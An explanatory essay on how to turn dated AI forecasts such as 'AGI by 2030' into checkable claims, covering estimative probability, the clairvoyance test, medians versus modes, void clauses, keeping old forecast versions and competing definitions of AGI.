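# Turning an AI forecast such as "by 2030" into a claim that can be checked

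## What a dated AI forecast leaves unsaid

A dated AI forecast is a statement that some development in artificial intelligence will happen by, in or around a given year. Many recent ones are for 2030 or a year close to it. They matter beyond the field because people cite them to argue for new laws, public spending or delays. Anyone who acts on such a forecast has reason to check whether it was right, but the usual wording makes that hard.

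Two statements from 2025 show the problem. In March, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced its response to a White House request for advice on a national AI plan. Its web page said "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". The page also listed policies Anthropic wanted, including tighter export controls on chips and 50 gigawatts of new power by 2027. In November, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, gave his current view as "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". His remark appears in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a post from the AI Futures Project, the research group he leads.

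Both statements sound definite enough to turn out right or wrong. Suppose, though, that somebody has to mark them in 2031.

### Five blanks

Anyone marking Kokotajlo's "around 2030" forecast would first have to know which event he meant. He was talking about "our timelines", and his group forecasts several milestones, from superhuman coding to superintelligence. His co-author Eli Lifland later recorded the remark as a forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most mental work. Lifland also had to guess the date. He plotted the remark at mid-2030 because there was no record of when in the year Kokotajlo meant; two months later, Kokotajlo's figure was December 2030. Lifland also took "around 2030" to be a median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. A reader could as easily take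 it for a mode, the single most likely year, which can be much earlier. AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had compared the group's old modal year with later figures that were not modes. None of this is much of a criticism of Kokotajlo, who was writing informally and whose group publishes a full probability distribution.

Anthropic defined the event more carefully. Its "powerful AI" has four properties: intellect at or above that of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use of every interface open to a person working at a computer, independent work on tasks that last up to weeks, and control of laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections. But the date and the degree of certainty changed from one text to the next. In the formal letter of 6 March, Anthropic (2025) wrote that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", which widens the window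 and turns an expectation into a possibility. Taken literally, "as soon as" fixes only the earliest date, so the claim would be consistent with arrival in 2035 or no arrival at all. Yet the same letter opens with an unqualified prediction that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which means before 20 January 2029. The press then changed the event too. In *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*, Semafor wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected such systems to "reach consumers as early as next year", although a system can emerge inside a laboratory long before anyone outside can use it.

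| Blank | Kokotajlo, November 2025 | The company's web page, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Which event | no milestone in the remark itself | "powerful AI" with four properties; no definition of "emerge" |
| Which window | "around 2030" | "late 2026 or early 2027", without a first or last day |
| What probability | "lots of uncertainty" | "we expect" |
| Under what conditions | none | none |
| Who decides | nobody | nobody |

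The sections below explain how to fill in these blanks. The fourth blank is the easiest to overlook. Most people who name a year for AGI assume, without saying so, that no war will cut off the supply of chips and no government will halt the training of large models. They seldom say what happens to the forecast if either assumption fails.

### Why a blank protects the forecaster

The philosopher Karl Popper called a claim falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be false. Popper (1957) recalled in *Science* that he had been thinking since 1919 about how to tell scientific theories from other kinds. One of his examples was Marxism. He said that Marx's followers once had a testable prediction about the coming revolution, and that when events contradicted it, they reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree.

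According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper allowed people to revise a theory that had failed a test, or to change a supporting assumption, as long as they aimed to make new predictions that could also fail. He objected to permanently protecting a theory with additions that nobody can test. By that standard, a forecaster who moves a date from 2027 to 2030 has done nothing wrong, provided the new forecast is as open to being proved wrong as the old one.

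A blank lets the forecaster make the addition after the event. Say that 2031 begins and no AI system does most skilled mental work. The forecaster can reply that "around 2030" takes in 2032, or that "lots of uncertainty" already covered a late arrival. An export ban may have slowed everything down. Or perhaps AGI in the intended sense did arrive, in 2028, and the critics have since raised the bar. A sceptic can play the same game in the other direction, by looking at a system that does almost everything and insisting that it is not the real thing. Nobody here need be dishonest. Each reading is a fair one while the blank stays open, and there is no earlier text to choose between them. (Filling every blank does not remove all the difficulty, since a forecast of 70% survives a miss, and whether anyone can falsify a probability is a question of its own.)

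### "Serious possibility"

Leaving one detail out of a forecast is enough to cause trouble. The standard example is an American intelligence estimate from March 1951, in which the agencies concluded that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". The estimate gave an event and a year but no odds.

A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, one of the officials behind the estimate, what odds he had in mind. In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalled answering that they were about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates, who had agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

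That spread was among the Board members who had written the estimate. Kent was more shaken by their failure to understand one another than by their failure to communicate with readers. This was the twenty-ninth estimate in the series, and he wondered whether any of the Board's apparent agreement over five months had been real. A follow-up, *NIE 29/1* (1951), repeated the phrase unchanged. No attack came that year, but this was weak evidence of whether the estimate had been right, because an analyst who had meant 80% and one who had meant 20% had both put their names to the same sentence, and the outcome counted only against the higher figure.

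Kent's story concerns one phrase and one committee, but business executives also disagree about what such phrases mean. In SmartOrg's *Decision Analysis for the Professional* (2021), a textbook on business decisions, consultants report that they have often asked senior executives to put ranges on words such as "unlikely". In any group of moderate size, some people's ranges for the same word do not overlap. One executive might take "unlikely" to mean 20 to 30%, and another less than 5%. The textbook acknowledges that the exercise is not rigorous.

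Kent's remedy was a chart with five bands, centred on 93% ("almost certain"), 75% ("probable"), 50%, 30% and 7%. He reserved "possible", without modifiers such as "serious", for things that might happen but to which nobody could attach odds. The chart is still useful for reading AI forecasts. Kent wanted "we expect" to sit with "probable", at about 75%, and he listed "could" as a synonym for "possible". On that reading, the forecast on Anthropic's web page carried odds of about three to one, and the one in its letter carried none. *The case for AGI by 2030* also quotes a forecast by Amodei with two dates: "Possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)". On Kent's chart only the second half carries odds, of about 93%, so that is the part to hold him to.

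Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the poets, thought the project was nonsense. One told him that his artificial definitions gave language a bogus precision, and Kent granted that many readers would miss the intended meaning however carefully a writer chose the word. The complaint has some force for AGI, since there are no past cases from which to calculate its odds. But a forecaster who writes "60%" is reporting a degree of belief and need not be claiming the accuracy of a measurement. The chart did not catch on in Kent's time. In 2015, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner reported in the Wall Street Journal (*How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts*) that the intelligence agencies had finally accepted the use of numbers.

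Tetlock, who has run large forecasting tournaments, thinks vagueness persists because it benefits pundits. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) said that prominent pundits are skilled at seeming to make risky predictions without doing so. They describe a vivid scenario but leave out the conditions, the time frame and the likelihood, so nobody can assess their accuracy. He called this rational, since the world is full of surprises and a pundit who commits to specifics will sooner or later lose credibility with followers.

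In *Revolutionizing the Assessment of Alpha-Pundits*, Tetlock proposed that a politically balanced panel of readers estimate the probability a pundit had meant, publish the figure and invite corrections. The former US Treasury Secretary Larry Summers had written that "the risks tilt heavily toward inflation rates below official targets". The panel read this as 70 to 99% and settled on 85%, while Tetlock's best tournament forecasters put the same outcome at 72%. The procedure is ingenious, but the 85% is the panel's estimate, and Summers could disown it. The quoted sentence also lacks a time period and a central bank, and adding a probability does little to supply them.

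### The clairvoyance test

Decision analysts, who advise organisations on choices under uncertainty, have a quick way of finding such gaps. They imagine putting the question to a clairvoyant who can see the future perfectly but has no expertise or analytical skill. The question counts as well defined if the clairvoyant could answer it at once, without asking what it means.

The test appears to go back to a conference paper that Carl Spetzler and Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein of the Stanford Research Institute presented in Atlantic City in November 1972. A journal version, *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis*, came out in 1975 (Spetzler and Staël von Holstein, 1975), and Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted the conference paper in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. Their example was the price of wheat in a given year. The clairvoyant cannot answer without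 knowing the quantity, the kind of wheat, the date, the exchange, and whether you want the buying or the selling price. The clairvoyant can, however, give a single number for the closing price of durum wheat on 30 June 1975 at the Chicago Commodity Exchange. Ronald Howard, a founder of the field, later described the same idea as a "clarity test" in *Decision Analysis* (1988).

SmartOrg calls the test "surprisingly difficult to pass", and Anthropic's sentence illustrates the difficulty. It leaves open whether a system emerges when training ends or when customers can use it, whether late 2026 starts in September or October, how many disciplines count as "most", and whether one system must have all four properties or several can have them between them. In the textbook's example, the clairvoyant looks up future production costs in a company's annual report. No such document records that an AI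 has matched a Nobel Prize winner in biology, and the clairvoyant lacks the expertise to judge whether it has. To pass the test, a forecaster has to name something the clairvoyant could read off, such as a score or a panel's published verdict.

According to the 1972 paper, people who give probabilities usually leave out possibilities like a war, a major strike or new price controls, because they do not feel responsible for considering them. When the result falls outside their range, they are less surprised than they should be and attribute it to a drastic change in circumstances. Spetzler and Staël von Holstein doubted that anyone could list every assumption, but they asked people to state the ones they were using so that somebody could put separate odds on those.

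A forecast that passes the test still has two of the five blanks open, because a clairvoyant needs neither a probability nor a judge. The forecaster also has to put the odds in writing, and everyone has to agree on who will judge the evidence when the date comes.

### What a government needs beyond this

A clear forecast of AGI by 2030 can be scored in 2031, but a government that wants to be ready by 2030 has to pass laws or build power stations some years earlier, while the forecast is still open. It therefore needs signs it can check along the way. Advice that includes dated forecasts does reach policy. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, Anthropic observed that many of the plan's recommendations reflected the company's March submission, though that does not show that the forecast date persuaded anyone.

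A government also has to justify its decisions to people who do not share its beliefs. Decision analysts treat a probability as a description of what one person knows. In the textbook's example, a company president gives a prospective oil field a 20% chance, a geologist who has read the latest surveys gives it 60%, and SmartOrg counts both as right given what each knows. That works for a firm, where one person decides whose number to use. The textbook leaves out public decisions because they have no single decision-maker or set of values. A legislator who puts the chance of AGI by 2030 at 5% will not vote for a budget just because a minister's advisers put it at 60%. But the legislator might accept a particular test result in 2028 as a reason to spend the money, if the two sides have written down the test beforehand and trust whoever reads the result.

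## Fixing the date, the probability and the conditions

A forecaster who names a year for AGI without a probability may mean the most likely year (the mode), the year by which arrival is as likely as not (the median), a year by which it is very likely (say 90%), or a year by which it is merely possible (say 10%). The mode and the median usually differ because forecasts of AGI are hardly ever symmetrical. AGI cannot arrive before the day of the forecast, so good luck can bring it forward by only a few years, while a stalled line of research can delay it by decades.

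Here is an invented forecast of the year in which AGI arrives, made in January 2025.

| Year of arrival | Chance | Total by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2% | 2% |
| 2026 | 8% | 10% |
| 2027 | 16% | 26% |
| 2028 | 12% | 38% |
| 2029 | 8% | 46% |
| 2030 | 6% | 52% |
| 2031 | 5% | 57% |
| 2032 | 4% | 61% |
| 2033–2035 | 10% | 71% |
| 2036–2040 | 9% | 80% |
| 2041–2050 | 8% | 88% |
| 2051–2060 | 4% | 92% |
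| later or never | 8% | 100% |

This forecaster considers 2027 the most likely year of arrival, but gives only a 26% chance of arrival by the end of that year. The chance of arrival reaches 10% by the end of 2026, 50% by about September 2030 and 90% by the end of 2055. The same person could therefore say "possibly 2026", "most likely 2027", "around 2030" or "almost certainly by 2055" without changing their mind.

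Real forecasts can be even more lopsided. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gave dates for an "Automated Coder", an AI so good that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| Forecaster | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
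| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

If a reporter asked these three how soon it could happen, their answers would be only five months apart and might look like a consensus, but the dates by which they were nearly sure it would have happened would differ by forty years. The right-hand tail also tends to get longer when progress disappoints. A reply on the AI Futures Project blog explained that a slow year might leave the forecasters less confident than before, because the same uncertainty would then be spread over more years.

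The best way to find out what a speaker meant is to ask how likely they think the development is to arrive before each of two or three dates. If the speaker won't answer, the wording may help, as it did with Anthropic's "as soon as" and Amodei's "almost certainly". A year alone doesn't show which meaning the speaker intended, so whoever scores the forecast should list every reading the words allow and call it wrong only if it fails on all of them.

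### What "2027" meant in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 3 April 2025) lays out a scenario, with dates, in which AI takes over AI research and then far surpasses people during 2027. The title gives a year but no probability.

When the team began writing, 2027 was roughly Kokotajlo's median, as Lifland recalled on the podcast AXRP, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. By the time they published, his median had slipped to 2028, according to co-author Scott Alexander's post *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten. They kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal year, "and because it would be annoying to change". Other members of the team had later medians, and Lifland's for AGI was 2031. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast" scenario, which means a chance of about one in five that things would go at least that quickly. Readers could not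 tell from the title that 2027 was now Kokotajlo's mode rather than his median. The team added a note about this to the scenario's web page on 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication.

About a month later, the group released a new forecasting model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the previous one had. Newspapers covered the change in January. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a reprint of a Guardian story, reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline". It said the forecast for autonomous coding had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s, and gave 2034 as the new horizon for superintelligence.

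AI Futures Project complained about this comparison. The new figure was not a median either, because it came from the default display on the model's website, which showed the result of setting every input to its median value. The display also used Lifland's inputs, while the stories were about Kokotajlo.

Setting every input to its median does not necessarily produce the median result. Suppose AGI needs two more steps, one after the other, and each independently has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten. The median for each step is one year, so a run on median inputs gives two years. But both steps take one year only 36% of the time, and the median total is eleven years.

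Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, a slip of two to three years. A reader who compared 2034 with the scenario, in which superintelligence arrives by early 2028, would have inferred a slip of about six years. The newspapers had the direction right, and the Irish Examiner printed a remark by Kokotajlo that would have corrected the comparison: "our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published". AI Futures Project admitted that it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

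The medians then reversed direction and moved about a year and a half earlier in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Its subtitle refers to the group's promise to update "in both directions". In August the medians moved earlier again, by a smaller amount. In the table, AGI means an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A dash means that the group's text gives no comparable date.

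| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo, AGI | Lifland, AGI | Kokotajlo, Automated Coder | Lifland, Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | – | – |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 | – | – |
| November 2025 | "around 2030" | 2035 | – | – |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | about 1.5 years sooner | about 1.5 years sooner | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
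| August 2026 | – | – | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Some of the April shift came from new data. The evaluation group METR tracks the length of the coding tasks that AI systems can complete, and the data had led both men to think that this length was doubling faster. Kokotajlo had also cut the task length that he thought an Automated Coder must manage at an 80% success rate, from three years of human work to one, because a new Claude model had impressed him. Both are legitimate reasons to revise a forecast, but an outsider can look up only the data.

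The largest jump came on 10 November 2026. METR had just estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, wrote that a Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human researchers, would probably arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also gave AGI, in the sense used in the table, a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

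Not everyone followed them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the shift was in the right direction, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) he put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), Tadepalli argued that METR's finding is about automating AI research and leaves open whether an AI that excels at research would soon excel at everything else.

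Tadepalli's post also shows how quickly a probability gets lost. Tadepalli reports the 35 to 65% correctly, but in the next sentence shortens it to "they predict superintelligence in 2027". A forecaster who says 35% thinks that non-arrival is nearly twice as likely as arrival. The group had done much the same in the full title of its own update, which says the intelligence explosion looks set to happen "in 2027 After All". A range is also hard to score. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2027, an author who said 35% will have done better than one who said 65%, so each author's figure needs to be listed by name.

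### "By 2030" and "around 2030"

If AGI arrives in March 2027, a forecast of "by 2030" will have been right, because "by" sets only a latest date. "Around 2030" also sets an earliest date, so that forecast would be wrong, or at least need explaining. People tend to forget the earliest date. Someone who has been warning that AGI is close will feel vindicated if it comes early, and sympathetic readers will probably agree. But an arrival in 2027 would catch out a government that had timed its laws and power stations for 2030, perhaps more badly than an arrival in 2033 would.

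To make "around" checkable, somebody has to replace it with an interval and a probability. The invented forecast above has its median in September 2030, so its author might well say "around 2030", and most listeners would take that to mean within a year or two. Yet the chance of arrival is only 19% for 2029 to 2031 and 35% for 2028 to 2032, so a more confident claim needs a wider interval than "around" suggests. The interval that holds the middle half of the probability, with a quarter on each side, runs from December 2027 to early 2038.

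It also helps to state how the rest of the probability divides. "19% between 1 January 2029 and 31 December 2031, 38% earlier and 43% later or never" commits the forecaster to a probability on each side of that period, and shows that they would be less surprised by 2027 than "around 2030" suggests.

Wide intervals are honest but hard to test. Halstead's 10% and 90% dates for an Automated Coder amount to an 80% chance of arrival between January 2027 and January 2050. This claim can be checked, and arrival in December 2026 would count against it as much as arrival in 2051, but for most of those 23 years nobody could call it wrong. Kokotajlo's 80% interval is a little over three years long, so far more arrival dates would count against his forecast.

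A one-sided claim such as "by 2030" gets full credit even if AGI arrives much earlier than the forecaster expected. A forecaster might put 60% on arrival before 2031 but only 3% on arrival before 2028. If AGI arrives in 2027, the 60% forecast looks good but the 3% forecast looks terrible. Stating the probability for several dates, such as before 2028, before 2031 and before 2041, shows both results and removes the need to choose between "by" and "around".

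### The edges of the window

"By 2030" can mean before 1 January 2030 or before 1 January 2031. In the invented forecast, the chance is 46% for the earlier date and 52% for the later one, so the same person could answer "probably not" or "probably" depending on which date they assume. If the speaker has not said which they mean, the later date is the fairer default for judging a claim that AGI will come, because a claim that fails on the later date also fails on the earlier one. The safest wording avoids "by" and gives an exact date and time zone, such as "before 1 January 2031, UTC".

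A median date without a month causes a similar problem. Lifland plots a bare year at its midpoint, so "2030" becomes 2030.5. This is sensible for a graph, since the error is at most six months, but it can show changes that the forecaster didn't make. Kokotajlo said "end of 2029" in August 2025, which Lifland plotted as 2030.0, and "around 2030" in November, which he plotted as 2030.5. If Kokotajlo was thinking of early 2030 both times, the half-year slip on the chart is an artefact of the plotting rule. The same can happen in the other direction. Lifland's own forecast of "2035" from November 2025 is plotted as 2035.5, and his "January 2035" from two months later as 2035.0, so he appears to have brought his forecast forward by six months when he may not have changed it at all.

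The forecast also needs a rule for which event has to happen inside the window. An AI system first exists in a laboratory, then the company announces it and may later release it to customers. For Anthropic's Mythos Preview, AI Futures Project gives a date of 7 April 2026 but notes that Anthropic had deployed it internally on 24 February, six weeks before. If a gap like that spanned New Year 2031, the result would depend on which event counted. Release is the easiest of the three to date, but a company may never release its most capable system. Announcement is also easy to date, but the company picks the day. First existence is closest to what people worry about, but outsiders learn of it late. A workable compromise is to require the system to have existed before 1 January 2031, and to accept evidence that comes out before 1 July 2031.

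Sceptics should have to meet the same standard. One sceptical claim is that on 1 January 2030 there will be no AGI, and that AGI will still not be imminent. This names a day, which is more than most forecasts do. But if "AGI by 2030" means by the end of that year, AGI could arrive in October 2030 and fit both that forecast and the sceptic's claim that there would be none on 1 January. Only the word "imminent" could make the two forecasts conflict, and it has no date, so it is unclear whether AGI ten months away would count. The sceptic could replace the word with a second deadline, such as "and none before 1 January 2033".

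The sceptic's claim also lacks a probability. In January 2026 Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had a median of January 2035 for AGI, so he too thought it more likely than not that there would be no AGI on 1 January 2030. The sceptic would need to add a probability, such as "95% sure", to distinguish their view from his.

### Conditions and the void clause

AI Futures Project's supplementary materials had implied that its dates allowed for non-technical delays, such as government intervention. In its August update, the group explained that its authors had not thought much about this, and that some had assumed the dates did not allow for such delays. It said its forecasts would from then on describe what happens if things go "as fast as is technically feasible", because this is more informative than guessing how much of a slowdown there will be.

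It is a defensible choice, but the number then answers a different question. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving before 2031 if nobody slows it down, thinks there is a 25% chance that somebody will, and in that case gives it 20%. The overall chance is

0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%.

The 60% assumes there is no slowdown, so it is useful to someone deciding whether to support one. Someone who wants to know what the world will be like in 2031 needs the 50%, which takes the chance of a slowdown into account. A newspaper that prints "60% chance of AGI by 2030" leaves out the condition and gives that reader a number that is too high.

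The condition matters here because the forecasters are campaigning against it. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that AI Futures Project had proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040, partly by slowing research and forcing AI companies to be more open. The November update calls for an industry-wide pause. If governments or companies take this advice, the dates will slip for a reason unrelated to the quality of the forecast, and it would be unfair to count that as a miss.

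But a loose condition can excuse any miss. Read literally, "as fast as is technically feasible" never holds, because companies use chips to serve customers when they could be training new models, and they hold systems back for testing. In 2031 a forecaster could point to either practice and say the condition had failed. The November wording, "no substantial deliberate slowdown", is better, although "substantial" still needs a number. If a war or an earthquake cut off the chip supply, the slowdown would not be deliberate, so a miss would still count against the forecaster.

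This is the job of a void clause, a written rule for when a forecast is cancelled and counts neither as right nor as wrong. A clause for a forecast of AGI before 1 January 2031 might read:

> This forecast is void if, before AGI arrives and before 1 January 2031, (a) the United States or China enforces, for at least six months in a row, a legal limit on the computing power used to train AI models that is below what the largest training run had already used; or (b) the three developers with the most computing power publicly suspend the training of more capable models for at least six months.

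An outsider could check each part in public records. A company that delays one model by eight weeks does not trigger the clause, and neither does a law that only requires safety reports. People can argue about the exact thresholds, but they have to do so now, while nobody knows whom the thresholds will favour. For the same reason, somebody other than the forecaster should declare the forecast void as soon as the six months are up, rather than wait until 2031 to see how things turned out.

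The clause must also apply whether or not the forecast comes true. If governments impose a limit in 2028 and AGI still arrives in 2030, the forecaster will want to count this as a success, and an especially impressive one. But if a slowdown voids the forecast only when it misses, the forecaster can't lose once a slowdown happens. The forecast is therefore void once the condition fails, whatever happens next, though an arrival before the limit took hold still counts. A sceptic who says there will be no AGI on 1 January 2030 needs the same clause, because a halt in 2028 would otherwise make that forecast succeed for reasons unrelated to the sceptic's arguments.

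Some people may prefer to extend the deadline by the length of any suspension instead of voiding the forecast. An eight-month suspension would then move the deadline from the end of December 2030 to the end of August 2031. But researchers would go on having ideas and factories would go on making chips while large training runs were suspended, so an eight-month suspension might delay progress by only three or four months. Voiding the forecast is cruder, but it avoids having to estimate the actual delay.

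Nobody learns from a void forecast, and this is a real drawback when the chance of a slowdown is 25%. The forecaster can fix this by also publishing the unconditional probability. In the example, they would publish both the 60% conditional probability and the 50% unconditional one, and the 50% would be scored in 2031 whatever governments had done.

### Keeping the old versions

Forecasters should update their forecasts when they learn something new. But if each new date replaces the last one, a forecaster can keep predicting AGI in three years and never be marked wrong. To prevent this, the record should keep every version of the forecast with its issue date and original wording, and each version should be scored when its own deadline arrives.

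Kokotajlo's record shows how this would work, and also that his dates have not simply receded. From December 2022 to January 2025, his median for AGI was 2027. If there is no AGI when 2028 begins, that forecast will have missed, even though he had moved his median to 2028 by February 2025 and to December 2030 a year later. The miss would prove little, because a median gives a 50% chance that AGI arrives by the stated date, and half of such claims should fail. It would still be recorded alongside the forecasts with later dates that did better.

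He repeated the 2027 median on several occasions, but these should not count as separate failures because they all depend on the same event. One way to score frequent updates is to weight each version by how long it stood. The 2027 median would then count for a little over two years, and the 2028 median that followed it for about six months. Weighting also prevents a good guess in the last few weeks from cancelling out years of error.

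The rule works only if the event stays the same, and some entries in the group's history do not meet that condition. The 2030 figure for November 2020 comes from a remark about a "point of no return", and the 2027 figure for November 2023 comes from an estimate of when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs. The earliest figure, 2070, is a median guessed from a 30% chance by 2040. Lifland labelled all this, and the entries are a useful history of how Kokotajlo's thinking changed. For scoring, though, a new definition starts a new forecast, and the old one remains open under its original definition until its deadline.

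The group has been fairly good about recording its misses. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the pace described in the scenario, a figure later revised to 75%. In November, Lifland and colleagues reported an error in the other direction. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had given a probability of under 4% to an acceleration as large as the one they now inferred from METR's report. They said this was unexpected under their model and listed possible explanations. If a Superhuman AI Researcher does arrive in 2027, the November forecast will deserve credit for predicting it some months ahead, but the August forecast will still have been too slow.

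In March 2025, Benjamin Todd published an article arguing that there was a "significant chance" of AGI by 2030. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that many readers accused him of falling for the hype of AI executives. When he returned to the article 19 months later, he found that his figures for where existing trends would lead by the end of 2026 were too low. He could check this because he had written the figures down. The "significant chance" is harder to check, and will be no easier to check in 2031, after the forecast's date has passed.

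## Choosing the event that has to happen

A forecaster who has settled the date, the odds and the void clause still has to say what must happen by that date. "AGI arrives" is too vague, because people use "AGI" for several developments that could come decades apart. Readers could therefore disagree about whether the forecast came true.

### Capability, deployment and effect

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the policy research organisation RAND, separates three stages that forecasters often treat as one. In the first, a system with the capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it. In the second, people have built it into widely used products and ways of working. In the third, it has measurable effects on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states.

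Computer scientists usually forecast the first stage and economists the third, so a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045" can both be right. Productivity across American manufacturing rose two to four decades after the first factories adopted electricity. AI may spread faster, since ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, and a capable enough system might help with its own adoption. Nobody knows how long the gap between stages will be, so a forecast about one stage can't be used as a forecast about another.

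AI's capabilities, deployment and economic effects have progressed at different speeds over the last two years. In August 2025, Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. It had reached 94% by September 2026, close to his 2030 figure more than three years early. Deployment was also faster than expected. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, thought OpenAI and Anthropic would have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. But Todd had also said that most of the economy would carry on as normal for a while, and he has been right so far, with no large effects on GDP or employment.

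### Performance across occupations

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of experts and superforecasters. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has one of the most detailed definitions of AGI in use. The system must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. It must also be able to outperform "the 90th percentile professional human employee", by the standards of 2025, on "at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks" in "every primarily non-physical occupation".

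Tying the comparison to 2025 stops the human standard from rising as professionals start using AI themselves. The cost limit rules out a demonstration that nobody could afford to repeat. The breadth requirement reflects the meaning of "general".

The definition's breadth is also its weakness, because a single occupation can keep the event from happening. If AI outperformed nearly all lawyers, accountants and programmers but still lagged behind good air traffic controllers, the event would not have happened. The definition also excludes any system that a company keeps to itself. If a laboratory built an AI that could do all the laboratory's research but never sold access to it, that AI would not count as AGI under LEAP's definition, although many safety researchers worry about that case.

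The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median of 2047. These dates assume that AGI arrives this century, so "experts expect AGI in 2050" would misreport them. Multiplying the experts' chances by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, with the chance reaching 50% around 2057. These figures are rough because the calculation multiplies the medians of different questions. For this event, 2030 is much earlier than the median expert forecast.

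Even the source of a forecast can change its wording slightly. A footnote in the institute's own post describes the event as outperforming "the top human performance" on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks. Beating the best person alive is much harder than beating someone at the 90th percentile. Whoever records the forecast should copy the wording of the question the panel answered.

### An employer's choice

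AI Futures Project defines its Automated Coder by an employer's preference rather than by performance on individual tasks. The Automated Coder exists once a company developing AGI "would rather lay off all of their human software engineers" than stop using AI for that work. That preference depends on everything that makes a worker useful, including skills nobody has thought to test, such as noticing when instructions make no sense. The group chose coding because automating it at an AI company may speed up the development of better AI, which could bring other events forward.

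A company can have an Automated Coder under this definition and still need its engineers. Suppose its engineers and AI together produce ten units of software a month, the AI alone would produce three, and the engineers alone would produce one. The company would rather lose the engineers than the AI, so it meets the definition, but laying off the engineers would cut its output by 70%.

The larger difficulty is that no company will ever face the choice, so an outsider can't observe which option it would prefer. Executives who are asked may have reasons to flatter their product. A forecaster could instead use something observable, such as a company running all its software work for a month without its engineers, but that is a harder test, so the date should move later. The event also covers only one occupation at one kind of company, so it could happen while AI was still poor at most other work.

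### A list of tasks

On 30 December 2024, the AI sceptic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, published a bet on the state of AI at the end of 2027. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight:

- follow a new film, know when to laugh and summarise it without spoilers or inventions
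- read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond its literal text
- write short biographies and obituaries to the standard of the New York Times without making anything up
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description
- write Pulitzer-calibre books
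- write Oscar-calibre screenplays
- make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries
- turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

AI must produce the books, screenplays and discoveries with little or no human help. The bet excludes physical tasks. It allows some tailoring for each task, but not ten completely separate systems. Each task must also take only modest resources, with suggested figures of about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. A task counts if AI could do it on those terms, even if nobody has built the system.

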